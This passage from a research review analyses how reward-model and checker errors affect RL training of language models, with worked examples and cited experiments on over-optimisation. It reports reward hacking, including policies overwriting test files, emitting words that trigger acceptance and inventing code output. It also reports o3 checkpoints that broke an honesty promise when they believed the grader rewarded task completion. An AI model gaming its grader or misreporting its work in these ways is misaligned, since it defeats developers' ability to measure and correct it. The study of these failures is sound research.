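Li and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how many problems the hack earns reward on. A weak test suite accepts wrong programs for one problem, whereas overwriting the test file works on all of them. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the relevant quantities in either study. It fits Zhang's result imperfectly, because it implies that isolated errors should have become rarer, but they stayed about as common. The base model also matters, since most models that had seen the trick still did not adopt it. Training seems to amplify hacking only when the model already has some tendency to hack, and most when the hack earns reward on many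 prompts.

Other work suggests that training does more than preserve what it finds. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual term for training with programmatic checkers. It derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, and produces this outcome in a language model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later checkpoints followed the grader more. Doing what the grader favors raises the reward on nearly every prompt, so we would expect shared parameters to amplify it.

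### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of checker error on larger models. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for one fault at a time.

A checker that rejected some right answers mostly delayed learning, because the policy could find other right answers that the checker accepted. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But if a checker rejects all the right answers in some domain, the policy has nothing to learn from and stops improving there.

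Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one, the policy soon earned the reward almost every time. Its accuracy then plateaued, because more precise answers earned no extra reward. When the checker accepted only the half of that range on one side of the right answer, the initial error rate fell but the final result was worse, probably because the reward then favoured consistent over- or underestimation.

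Gupta and Joshi report results for one checker that accepted every answer containing "Certainly" and another that accepted every answer containing "python". Accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and invented the output.

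Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. If these answers are usually worse than average, rewarding the trigger teaches the policy a bad method. Gupta and Joshi add that the loss in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the trigger's initial frequency. Apart from a scaling factor, this product is the covariance between the true reward and the trigger's presence in the base policy's answers, so the covariance identity explains this pattern too.

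Using a correct checker every ten steps let policies that would have plateaued improve, but with a delay. Preventing collapse required using one every two steps. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the finding that checkers do harm when they accept answers too readily. It compares seven faulty checkers with an exact reward that also covers the reasoning behind an answer. Training on one such checker lowered the true reward in every replication, and training on another did even more damage.

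From 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still harm training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

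Zhu and Kang came especially close to testing a reward that shares the policy's mistakes, by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the references replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced. The harm was therefore gradual, without the sudden collapse that an easy trigger can cause. Even full replacement did not make every reference wrong, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.

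### What carries over to learned reward models

Most of these experiments used programs that accept or reject answers, and many of the faults were artificial. The algebra applies to any reward, including the score of a learned reward model, because GRPO's update depends on the reward only through the advantages, but a learned model makes different kinds of errors than these programs do.

A learned reward model has some error on almost every answer, whereas a checker can be exactly right on most prompts and wrong on a few. If the reward model scores long or confident answers too highly, it tends to do so on every prompt. Larger batches do not cancel these errors because they push the policy in the same direction across prompts. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, whose policies drifted towards lists or longer summaries even with an ensemble of five reward models.

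A word as simple as "python" can trigger approval from a language model acting as a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge tended to approve answers with a generic opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never found the other two.

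Reinforcement learning should amplify a reward model's factual errors more when they follow a rule. Suppose a reward model accepts Sydney as the capital of Australia but scores answers about other countries correctly. This error affects one prompt in a large batch and should have little influence on the rest. The other prompts may even discourage the policy from habitually naming a country's largest city, since that answer is wrong for Turkey, Canada and Brazil. But if the reward model also accepts Istanbul, Toronto and São Paulo, the habit is rewarded for almost every country, and training should strengthen it.

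This is an extrapolation, because the prompts in Li and colleagues' experiment shared an identical wrong answer rather than a way of reasoning. Even if it is right, cancelling an isolated error doesn't supply the missing fact. Discouraging the habit of naming the largest city may make "Sydney" less likely, but it doesn't specifically favor "Canberra" over "Melbourne". Wilson and colleagues point out that isolated errors can also accumulate if training returns to the same prompts many times.

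### Errors that help

So far, an error has at best done no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors make the true reward rise faster than correct scores would. Their analysis returns to a single prompt. In its simplest case, each answer has its own parameter, called a logit, and an answer with a higher logit is more probable. During training, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

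π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow much faster than a rare answer that is excellent. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre answer's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer, and the best one becomes even rarer. Training can then stall for a very long time, because hardly any samples are better than the mediocre answer.

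Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, and the mediocre answer's logit slowly declines. The policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They call an error benign if it has almost no effect on training. An error is benign when the policy hardly ever gives the misjudged answer. It is usually also benign when the wrong score is still below the average reward, as long as the answer is not the best one. An error is harmful when a bad answer gets the top score. A middling score for a common bad answer is also harmful, because the policy may stall on that answer.

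This matters for programmatic checkers that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the policy could end up learning only the easier one. It learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, presumably because fully correct answers were too rare to learn from.

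The theory leaves out the effects of other prompts, which mattered a lot in the experiments above, and assumes exact gradients and a very simple policy. Similarity between answers can change the outcome too. If learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more probable, stalling is less of a problem.

### Why the same reward model suits one policy and not another

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach a policy almost nothing, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this with the reward variance, which is the spread of the scores over the policy's own answers:

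Var(r) = ½ × average of ( r(y) − r(y′) )²

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r) to the power −1/3. With low variance, progress is slow no matter how accurate the ranking is. Best-of-N does not have this problem.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. One reward model ranked all answers correctly but gave them very similar scores. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones, which correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's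 own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the artificial reward model, which was perfectly accurate by design. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because the true reward stops rising sooner, and may fall, when the reward model is inaccurate. High variance can also come from differences irrelevant to the policy's main mistake. Model C's scores, for instance, vary only because of "Auckland".

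The variance depends on the policy's answers, so it differs between policies. Model A scores "Canberra" 2 and every other city 0. For the policy that answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, the variance is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. For a policy that does so 0.1% of the time, it is about 0.004. The reward model is the same in both cases, but the second policy can learn from it only very slowly.

Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models with several policies based on Pythia and Llama, and found that the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its scores the most, but true reward did not rise as much because it ranked answers poorly.

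## How does over-optimisation differ when errors are shared and when they are the reward model's own?

In most experiments on over-optimisation, the true reward rises before it falls, so developers get some real improvement and a chance to stop in time. We should expect that pattern when the reward model overrates answers that the policy rarely gives. If the reward model overrates the policy's most common mistake, the true reward can fall from the first step, and the usual warning signs are weaker.

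### The rise and fall of true reward

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each one and tracked the gold score.

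Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score then followed one of two curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

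With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined less afterwards. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

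Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, only half the improvement is real, but the true reward never falls. When the true reward does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

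This design cannot detect a mistake that the gold scorer makes too. The policy, the small reward models and the gold scorer all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, so they may have shared misconceptions. Model B in the worked example rates "Sydney" above "Canberra". If the gold scorer gave the same scores as B, training on B would appear to raise the true reward and show no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from applying to human preferences, and that the setup leaves out mistakes in the labels.

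### What later measurements changed

The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold scorer. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Over-optimisation can therefore arise from fitting a policy directly to a limited set of comparisons, even without a scorer that the policy can exploit during training.

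Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then a policy with a KL budget of K and a reward model trained on M comparisons can gain at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

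where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The KL budget limits the gain in the same way, because it restricts how selectively the policy can choose. A budget much larger than log(pM) only leaves more room for over-optimisation, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural).

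Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons. Their gold scorer was a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama, and the policy and smaller reward models were Qwen models. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed a straight line in √log M, although for the smallest reward model a line in log M fitted almost equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit, and this 500-fold increase in M raises √log M by only 40%.

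Taking the gold scorer from another model family reduces the risk of hiding shared errors but does not remove it. The theory also assumes that label errors are random, so it does not cover a misconception that most labellers share. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

### How reward error grows with optimisation

Weakening the KL penalty makes a given reward error matter much more. Write δ(y) for the reward error, r* for the true reward, π† for the optimal policy under the true reward and π̂ for the optimal policy under the reward model. Because the reward model's score is r* + δ, the formula for the optimal policy gives

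π̂(y) = π†(y) exp( δ(y)/λ ) / E†[ exp(δ/λ) ]

where E† is an average over the answers of π†. Training on the reward model therefore has the same result as training on the true reward and then multiplying each answer's probability by exp(δ/λ). An answer that the reward model overrates by four points gains a factor of 2.7 at λ = 4, 7.4 at λ = 2 and 55 at λ = 1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward, which in this notation is the negative of the covariance between r* and exp(δ/λ)/E†[exp(δ/λ)] over the answers of π†. The loss is large when worse-than-average answers have the large positive errors. The factor grows exponentially, but the loss has a limit because the share of right answers cannot fall below zero. They prove this result but do not test it on trained policies.

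### Does best-of-N always go wrong in the end?

Best-of-N is subject to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring of N answers is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and more so as N grows.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the decline inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but in their own analysis the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout as N increases. They state a theorem that it changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward function.

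That claim is too general. Suppose the good answers are those that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th. The chance of picking a good answer rises from 41% at N = 1 to 63% at N = 3, falls to 30% at N = 22, and returns to 63% by N = 100. The claim does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

In the worked example, the policy answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 60% and "Auckland" 10%. Model D ranks "Auckland" first and "Canberra" second. Using D to choose the best of N answers raises the share of right answers from 30% to 53% at N = 4, because most sets of four contain no "Auckland". The share then falls to 34% at N = 10 and 12% at N = 20. Model B ranks "Sydney" first, so choosing with B lowers the share to 15% at N = 2 and below 3% at N = 4.

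### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of one of the base policy's answers scoring above t is 1/t². One answer in a trillion then scores above a million. If training raises the frequency of such answers to one in 100,000, the average score rises by at least 10 points, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Even more extreme answers would allow a larger rise at a smaller KL divergence. If the true reward has no heavy tail, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the policy's score rises with almost no improvement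 in its true quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward itself has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails if the reward model systematically overrates bad answers, as it does when it shares the policy's misconceptions.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for texts that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the base policy and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Heavy tails are therefore more a risk with future reward models than a documented problem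 with these two, and capping the score prevents them.

### The same error on a common answer and a rare one

Models B and D let us compare a shared error with one that is the reward model's own. If model A's scores are the true reward, B and D each overrate one answer by four points. In B that answer is "Sydney", the policy's favourite, and in D it is "Auckland", which the policy rarely gives. The table shows the result of training the policy to the optimum at λ = 1. The last column gives the KL divergence that the policy approaches as the penalty goes to zero.

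| Reward model | Right answers, from 30% | Rise in average score | KL divergence | KL divergence, λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 76% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| B: shares the misconception | 6% | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| D: has its own flaw | 27% | 2.17 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

With D, accuracy first rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. By the time it is back at its starting level, the policy's KL divergence is about twice what it is with model A at the same penalty. With B, accuracy falls from the start, but the score rises about as much as it does under a perfect reward model, and the KL divergence is smaller. Someone who saw only the score and the KL divergence could easily mistake B for A.

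In the last column, there is almost no penalty, so the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer y and its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/π₀(y)). This is less than log 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the base policy already gives that answer more than half the time. The more likely the base policy is to give a wrong answer, the less the policy has to change to give it every time. A limit on the KL divergence is therefore a poor way to detect shared errors.

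This argument relies on a model with three one-word answers. In a long answer, the KL divergence also includes changes in wording, format and length, which could easily hide a difference of half a nat about one claim. A reward model's own errors can also leave the KL divergence small, for example when they are heavy-tailed. And most experiments report averages over many prompts. If a reward model resembled A on 70% of prompts and B on the other 30%, average accuracy would rise smoothly from 30% towards 70% as the penalty weakened, even though training would make the policy worse on the B prompts.

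### Experiments that bear on the contrast

A reward model made from the policy itself seems the most likely to share its errors. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments, using the same model as the judge in each case. A much stronger Claude model played the human expert, and its scores stood in for the true reward.

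The expert's scores rose at first and then fell, within a few hundred steps. At their peak, the policy had achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores for stories, and 39% for experiment plans. So using a judge from the same model does not necessarily cause an immediate decline. This is compatible with the argument above, because a model may recognise many weaknesses in its own writing while sharing others, and the average score reflects both. But Ye and Benton did not separate errors that the judge shared with the policy from errors of its own, so their results cannot confirm the contrast. The 39% may also overstate the improvement, since Haiku and its expert come from the same developer and may share some preferences.

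*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures the true reward exactly, which makes the divergence easier to interpret. In its task, rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the rules are programs, the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered.

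One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features never lowered the score. After 150 training steps, the policy cited seven or eight of the ten features on average. In one example, it cited eight where three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

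This checker was a program, so its error did not come from shared pretraining. But the policy was already citing five or six features when training began, and the checker rewarded it for citing more. In this respect, the checker's error is more like a shared error than like model D's flaw, which favours a rare answer. The size of the effect is uncertain. Training on the faulty checker gave a result 0.218 points lower than training on the exact reward in the original setup, but only 0.017 to 0.096 points lower in ten replications.

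The researchers also compared checkers that were too generous with ones that were too strict. For the same amount of misranking, the generous ones did 2.3 times as much damage (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). In the replication the ratio was 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Their explanation is that a generous checker gives the policy a bad behaviour to optimise towards, while a strict one mostly withholds reward from good behaviour.

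### Policies that aim at the grader

So far, the policy has found a reward model's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop fitting once policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models were too weak to do.

Recent models have at least one ingredient of this, because they adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards. In one test, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* fine-tuned two copies of each o3 checkpoint on invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

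A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate test of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and by 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the documents used to teach them about the grader may have changed more than the intended belief. Even so, the difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain unless the late checkpoint takes account of what the grader rewards.

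Shared errors are harder to distinguish from the reward model's own when the policy predicts what the grader will reward. Such a policy might answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital because it predicts that the grader will reward that answer, even though it would otherwise answer "Canberra". This looks like a shared error, but the policy already has the correct information, so changing its prediction about the grader could be enough to change the answer. The policy might also infer a flaw in the reward model before sampling any answer that exploits it, so the rarity of such answers under the base policy would give less protection.

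### Which remedies help in which case

A stronger KL penalty helps against a reward model's own errors when those errors concern rare answers and are not extreme. For this to work with model D, λ must stay above about 1.1. With model B, a stronger penalty only limits the damage. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and only made training settle earlier, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

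**Early stopping** works in much the same way. With D, accuracy peaks when the KL divergence is about a quarter of a nat. With B, it is best not to train at all. Finding the right stopping point in either case requires some measurements of the true reward. Ye and Benton checked about 100 answers with the expert every 50 steps, because when training began to do harm varied a lot between runs and the harm was hard to reverse.

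Khalaf and colleagues use a similar idea for best-of-N. Their method uses a sample of true scores to calculate how many answers to draw (N), or how strongly to favour the top-scoring one. In one artificial test, the reward model's scores were wrong only for its top 5% of answers, and choosing less greedily raised the true reward by about 10% once N reached roughly 50. When a reward model's scores consistently conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore them. This calibration can reveal that a reward model is harmful, but it can't supply the right answer.

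**Pessimistic scoring** lowers an answer's score when the reward model is likely to be unreliable on it, for instance because the answer is unlike the model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-N on GSM8K. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary scores, but kept improving with pessimistic scores.

The worked example suggests that pessimism about unfamiliar answers can make a shared error worse. Suppose we subtract 2 log(1/π₀(y)) from each score, so that rarer answers lose more. With model D at λ = 1, the share of right answers then rises to 42% instead of falling to 27%. With model B, it falls to 2% instead of 6%, because "Sydney" is the most familiar answer and loses the least. Penalising answers on which an ensemble disagrees also doesn't correct errors that all its members share.

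**Refreshing the reward model** means collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers and training the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same after each refresh and that the distances d add up. If k reward models, used one after another, cover a total distance d, the final true reward is

R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single reward model is β d log k. Refreshing reduces the loss from moving into unfamiliar answers, but not the loss from random noise.

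Refreshing works particularly well for a reward model's own errors, because training makes the policy produce them more often. Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers drawn from the policy. Before training, only 6% of pairs contain both "Canberra" and "Auckland". After training on D at λ = 1, 35% do, so labellers get more chances to correct the mistake. Training on B instead reduces the share of pairs containing both "Canberra" and "Sydney" from 36% to 12%. For shared errors, it is therefore better to collect comparisons early or to have labellers mark single answers as right or wrong. Labellers marking single answers after training would see "Sydney" 93% of the time, although this helps only if they know it is wrong.

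Ye and Benton's results show that a knowledgeable source can add a lot. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written assessments of fresh answers gave the policy about 80% of the possible improvement in stories, with up to 20 times fewer assessments than training directly on the expert's scores. The full improvement took a third as many assessments as direct training for stories and a tenth as many for experiment plans. Updating only the judge's instructions achieved no more than about 35% of the possible improvement, and updates after the first helped little. Judges trained on the expert's scores without its reasoning were much easier to over-optimise against.

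Some methods update the reward model without new labels. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal representations into the reward model and keep updating its final layers during training. This raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, and by 6.3 points on summaries of Reddit posts. The updates use the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. They may help it keep up with a changing policy, but if it already scores "Sydney" above "Canberra", training on its own rankings will reinforce that error.

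## How can one test whether a reward model adds knowledge or shares the policy's errors?

A stronger KL penalty can help against errors that only the reward model makes, but it only limits the damage from errors it shares with the policy. Developers therefore need to know which kind they have, preferably before training. They usually assess a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which does little to distinguish the two.

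### Why benchmark accuracy does not answer the question

For the benchmark RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took right and wrong answers from 20 language models and some human writers. A given policy would never write many of these wrong answers, and the benchmark may not include the mistakes it makes most often. Accuracy also weights every prompt equally, so models B and D in the worked example can have the same accuracy but opposite effects on the policy.

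Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels at random for each, and treated each in turn as the true reward. For each of the other nine, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising a policy against that model by the gain from optimising it against the true reward itself. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The setup also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differed mainly in random noise, and any misconception inherited from Llama 3 8B counted as true.

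Accuracy did much worse in an experiment by Shang and colleagues with 13 varied reward models and four policies. They proposed a harm-aware accuracy, based on their finding that an answer scoring below the policy's average usually loses probability anyway. An example counts as correct if

highest score of a worse answer < max( score of the better answer, V )

where V is the average score the reward model gives to the policy's own answers. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

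Harm-aware accuracy does not separate shared errors from other errors. Models B and D give their overrated answers 4 points, above the averages of 3 and 1, so both still get 50%. The measure can also miss an error that matters. Suppose the policy answers "Sydney" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "Melbourne" 10%, and the reward model scores them 4, 1 and 2. "Melbourne" scores below the average of 2.9, so the measure does not count its ranking above "Canberra" as an error, although "Canberra" is about to lose probability too.

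Weighting each example by the probability of its answers would separate B from D, but it did not consistently help in Shang and colleagues' experiments. They used the average probability per token, which may differ little between an answer the policy often gives and one it never gives, so this was a weak test of the idea.

A reward model can become more useful while its benchmark score falls. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scoring layers on top of a frozen model that reads images and text. The first versions learned to score an image's real caption above an altered copy. The researchers then retrained the layer on the policy's own outputs, using an automatic check to separate successes from failures. Choosing captions with the retrained layer cut the policy's hallucination rate (how often it mentions objects that are not in the picture)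 by 5.1 percentage points. The retrained layer's accuracy on the benchmark VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier versions that had not reduced hallucination.

The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of mistake. The improvement also did not clearly carry over to training the policy. One round of DPO on pairs labelled by the check reduced the policy's hallucination rate from 44.6% to 41.4%, but random pairs reduced it to 41.2%. The result still supports testing a reward model on the mistakes of the policy it will score.

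### Rank the right answer against the policy's favourite

The most direct test uses questions with trusted answers. For each question, one can sample perhaps 64 solutions from the policy, group them by final answer, and keep the question if the most frequent answer is wrong. One can then count how often the reward model scores the right answer above that wrong one. If several solutions reach the same answer, their highest score matters most for best-of-N, while their average score is a better guide to reinforcement learning.

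The test should also include the remaining questions, where the policy's favourite answer is right, because a reward model can overturn right answers. For these questions, the test compares the favourite with the most frequent wrong answer. The table shows invented results for two reward models on 1,000 questions.

| Measure | Questions | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a public benchmark | – | 92% | 88% |
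| Favourite wrong, right answer scores higher (rescues) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 120 (60%) |
| Favourite right, wrong answer scores higher (regressions) | 800 | 16 (2%) | 40 (5%) |
| Accuracy if the higher-scoring answer wins | 1,000 | 84.4% | 88.0% |

The policy's top answer is right on 80% of the questions and wrong on the other 200. Reward model X scores higher on the benchmark than reward model Y, but X shares 140 of the policy's 200 errors, while Y shares 80. Y therefore corrects the policy more, even after accounting for the additional questions on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

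The rescue rate means little without the rate at which right favourites are overturned. Random scores would rescue 100 of the 200 wrong favourites, more than X does, but would also overturn 400 right ones. If the policy gives a right and a wrong answer almost equally often, chance decides which one looks like the favourite, so it is safer to select the questions with one set of sampled answers and confirm them with another.

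On some questions, none of the 64 samples will contain the right answer. Adding a reference solution written by someone else supplies one, but the reward model may then respond to its style. This effect can be strong. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scoring layer to prefer human captions to the policy's captions of the same images, it scored 36% on one benchmark, below chance, and consistently picked the more hallucinated captions. It is better to draw more samples, or to report these questions separately as ones where the policy produced no correct answer.

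One finding seems to be evidence against testing a reward model on the policy's own answers. When Wen, Lou and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark with answers from the policy they were going to train, its correlation with the PPO results rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but its correlation with best-of-N fell from 0.75 to 0.64. However, they averaged over all prompts, including those the policy already answered correctly. Using answers from the policy being trained may not be enough if the test does not also separate the wrong answers the policy favours from the rest.

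### Estimate the gain before training

The covariance identity turns the same samples into a forecast. Draw n answers to a prompt from the base policy, and record the reward model's score r and the trusted true reward r* of each. With Z now estimated as the average of exp(r/λ) over the sample, give each answer the weight w = exp(r/λ)/Z. Then

predicted gain = average of w r* − average of r*

predicted KL divergence = (average of w r) / λ − log Z

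Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" three times, "Sydney" six times and "Auckland" once. For model B at λ = 1, the predicted gain is −0.24 and the predicted KL divergence is 0.30, the same as in the exact calculation. The same samples can be used to repeat this for several values of λ and see how the result depends on the penalty.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that such estimates usually settle with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, though they need more when λ is small. They suggest using the estimates to choose between reward models without training a policy. Their experiments estimated only the rise in the reward model's own score, so nobody has yet shown in practice that the method picks the best reward model. The method also needs a trusted judgement of every sampled answer, which is easy to get when a program can compare answers with a reference but hard to get for essays.

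The forecast can be badly wrong when the sample misses an answer. Suppose the policy answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Auckland" once in a thousand times, and "Sydney" the rest of the time. About 37% of samples of 1,000 answers will then contain no "Auckland". For model D at λ = 0.25, the forecast from such a sample is that training will make the policy right 99.9% of the time. At the true optimum, the policy is right only 9% of the time, because "Auckland" becomes its most common answer. The forecast also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out errors that training amplifies across prompts. In addition, reinforcement learning may stop well short of the optimum.

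For a judge that only accepts or rejects, there is a simpler version. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the verifier gain as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

On a single prompt, this is what the covariance identity gives as the penalty goes to zero. In tests with 144 solver-judge pairs, it predicted the actual improvement from resampling until the judge accepts an answer, and it did so better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

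Lu and colleagues calculate the verifier gain over a whole dataset, so it can be positive even when accuracy doesn't improve on any single prompt. For example, a policy might always be right on half the prompts and always wrong on the other half, while the judge accepts every answer on the first half and none on the second. All accepted answers are right, so the gain is 50 points, but resampling corrects nothing. Calculating the gain for each prompt first avoids this problem.

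### Plot true quality against N

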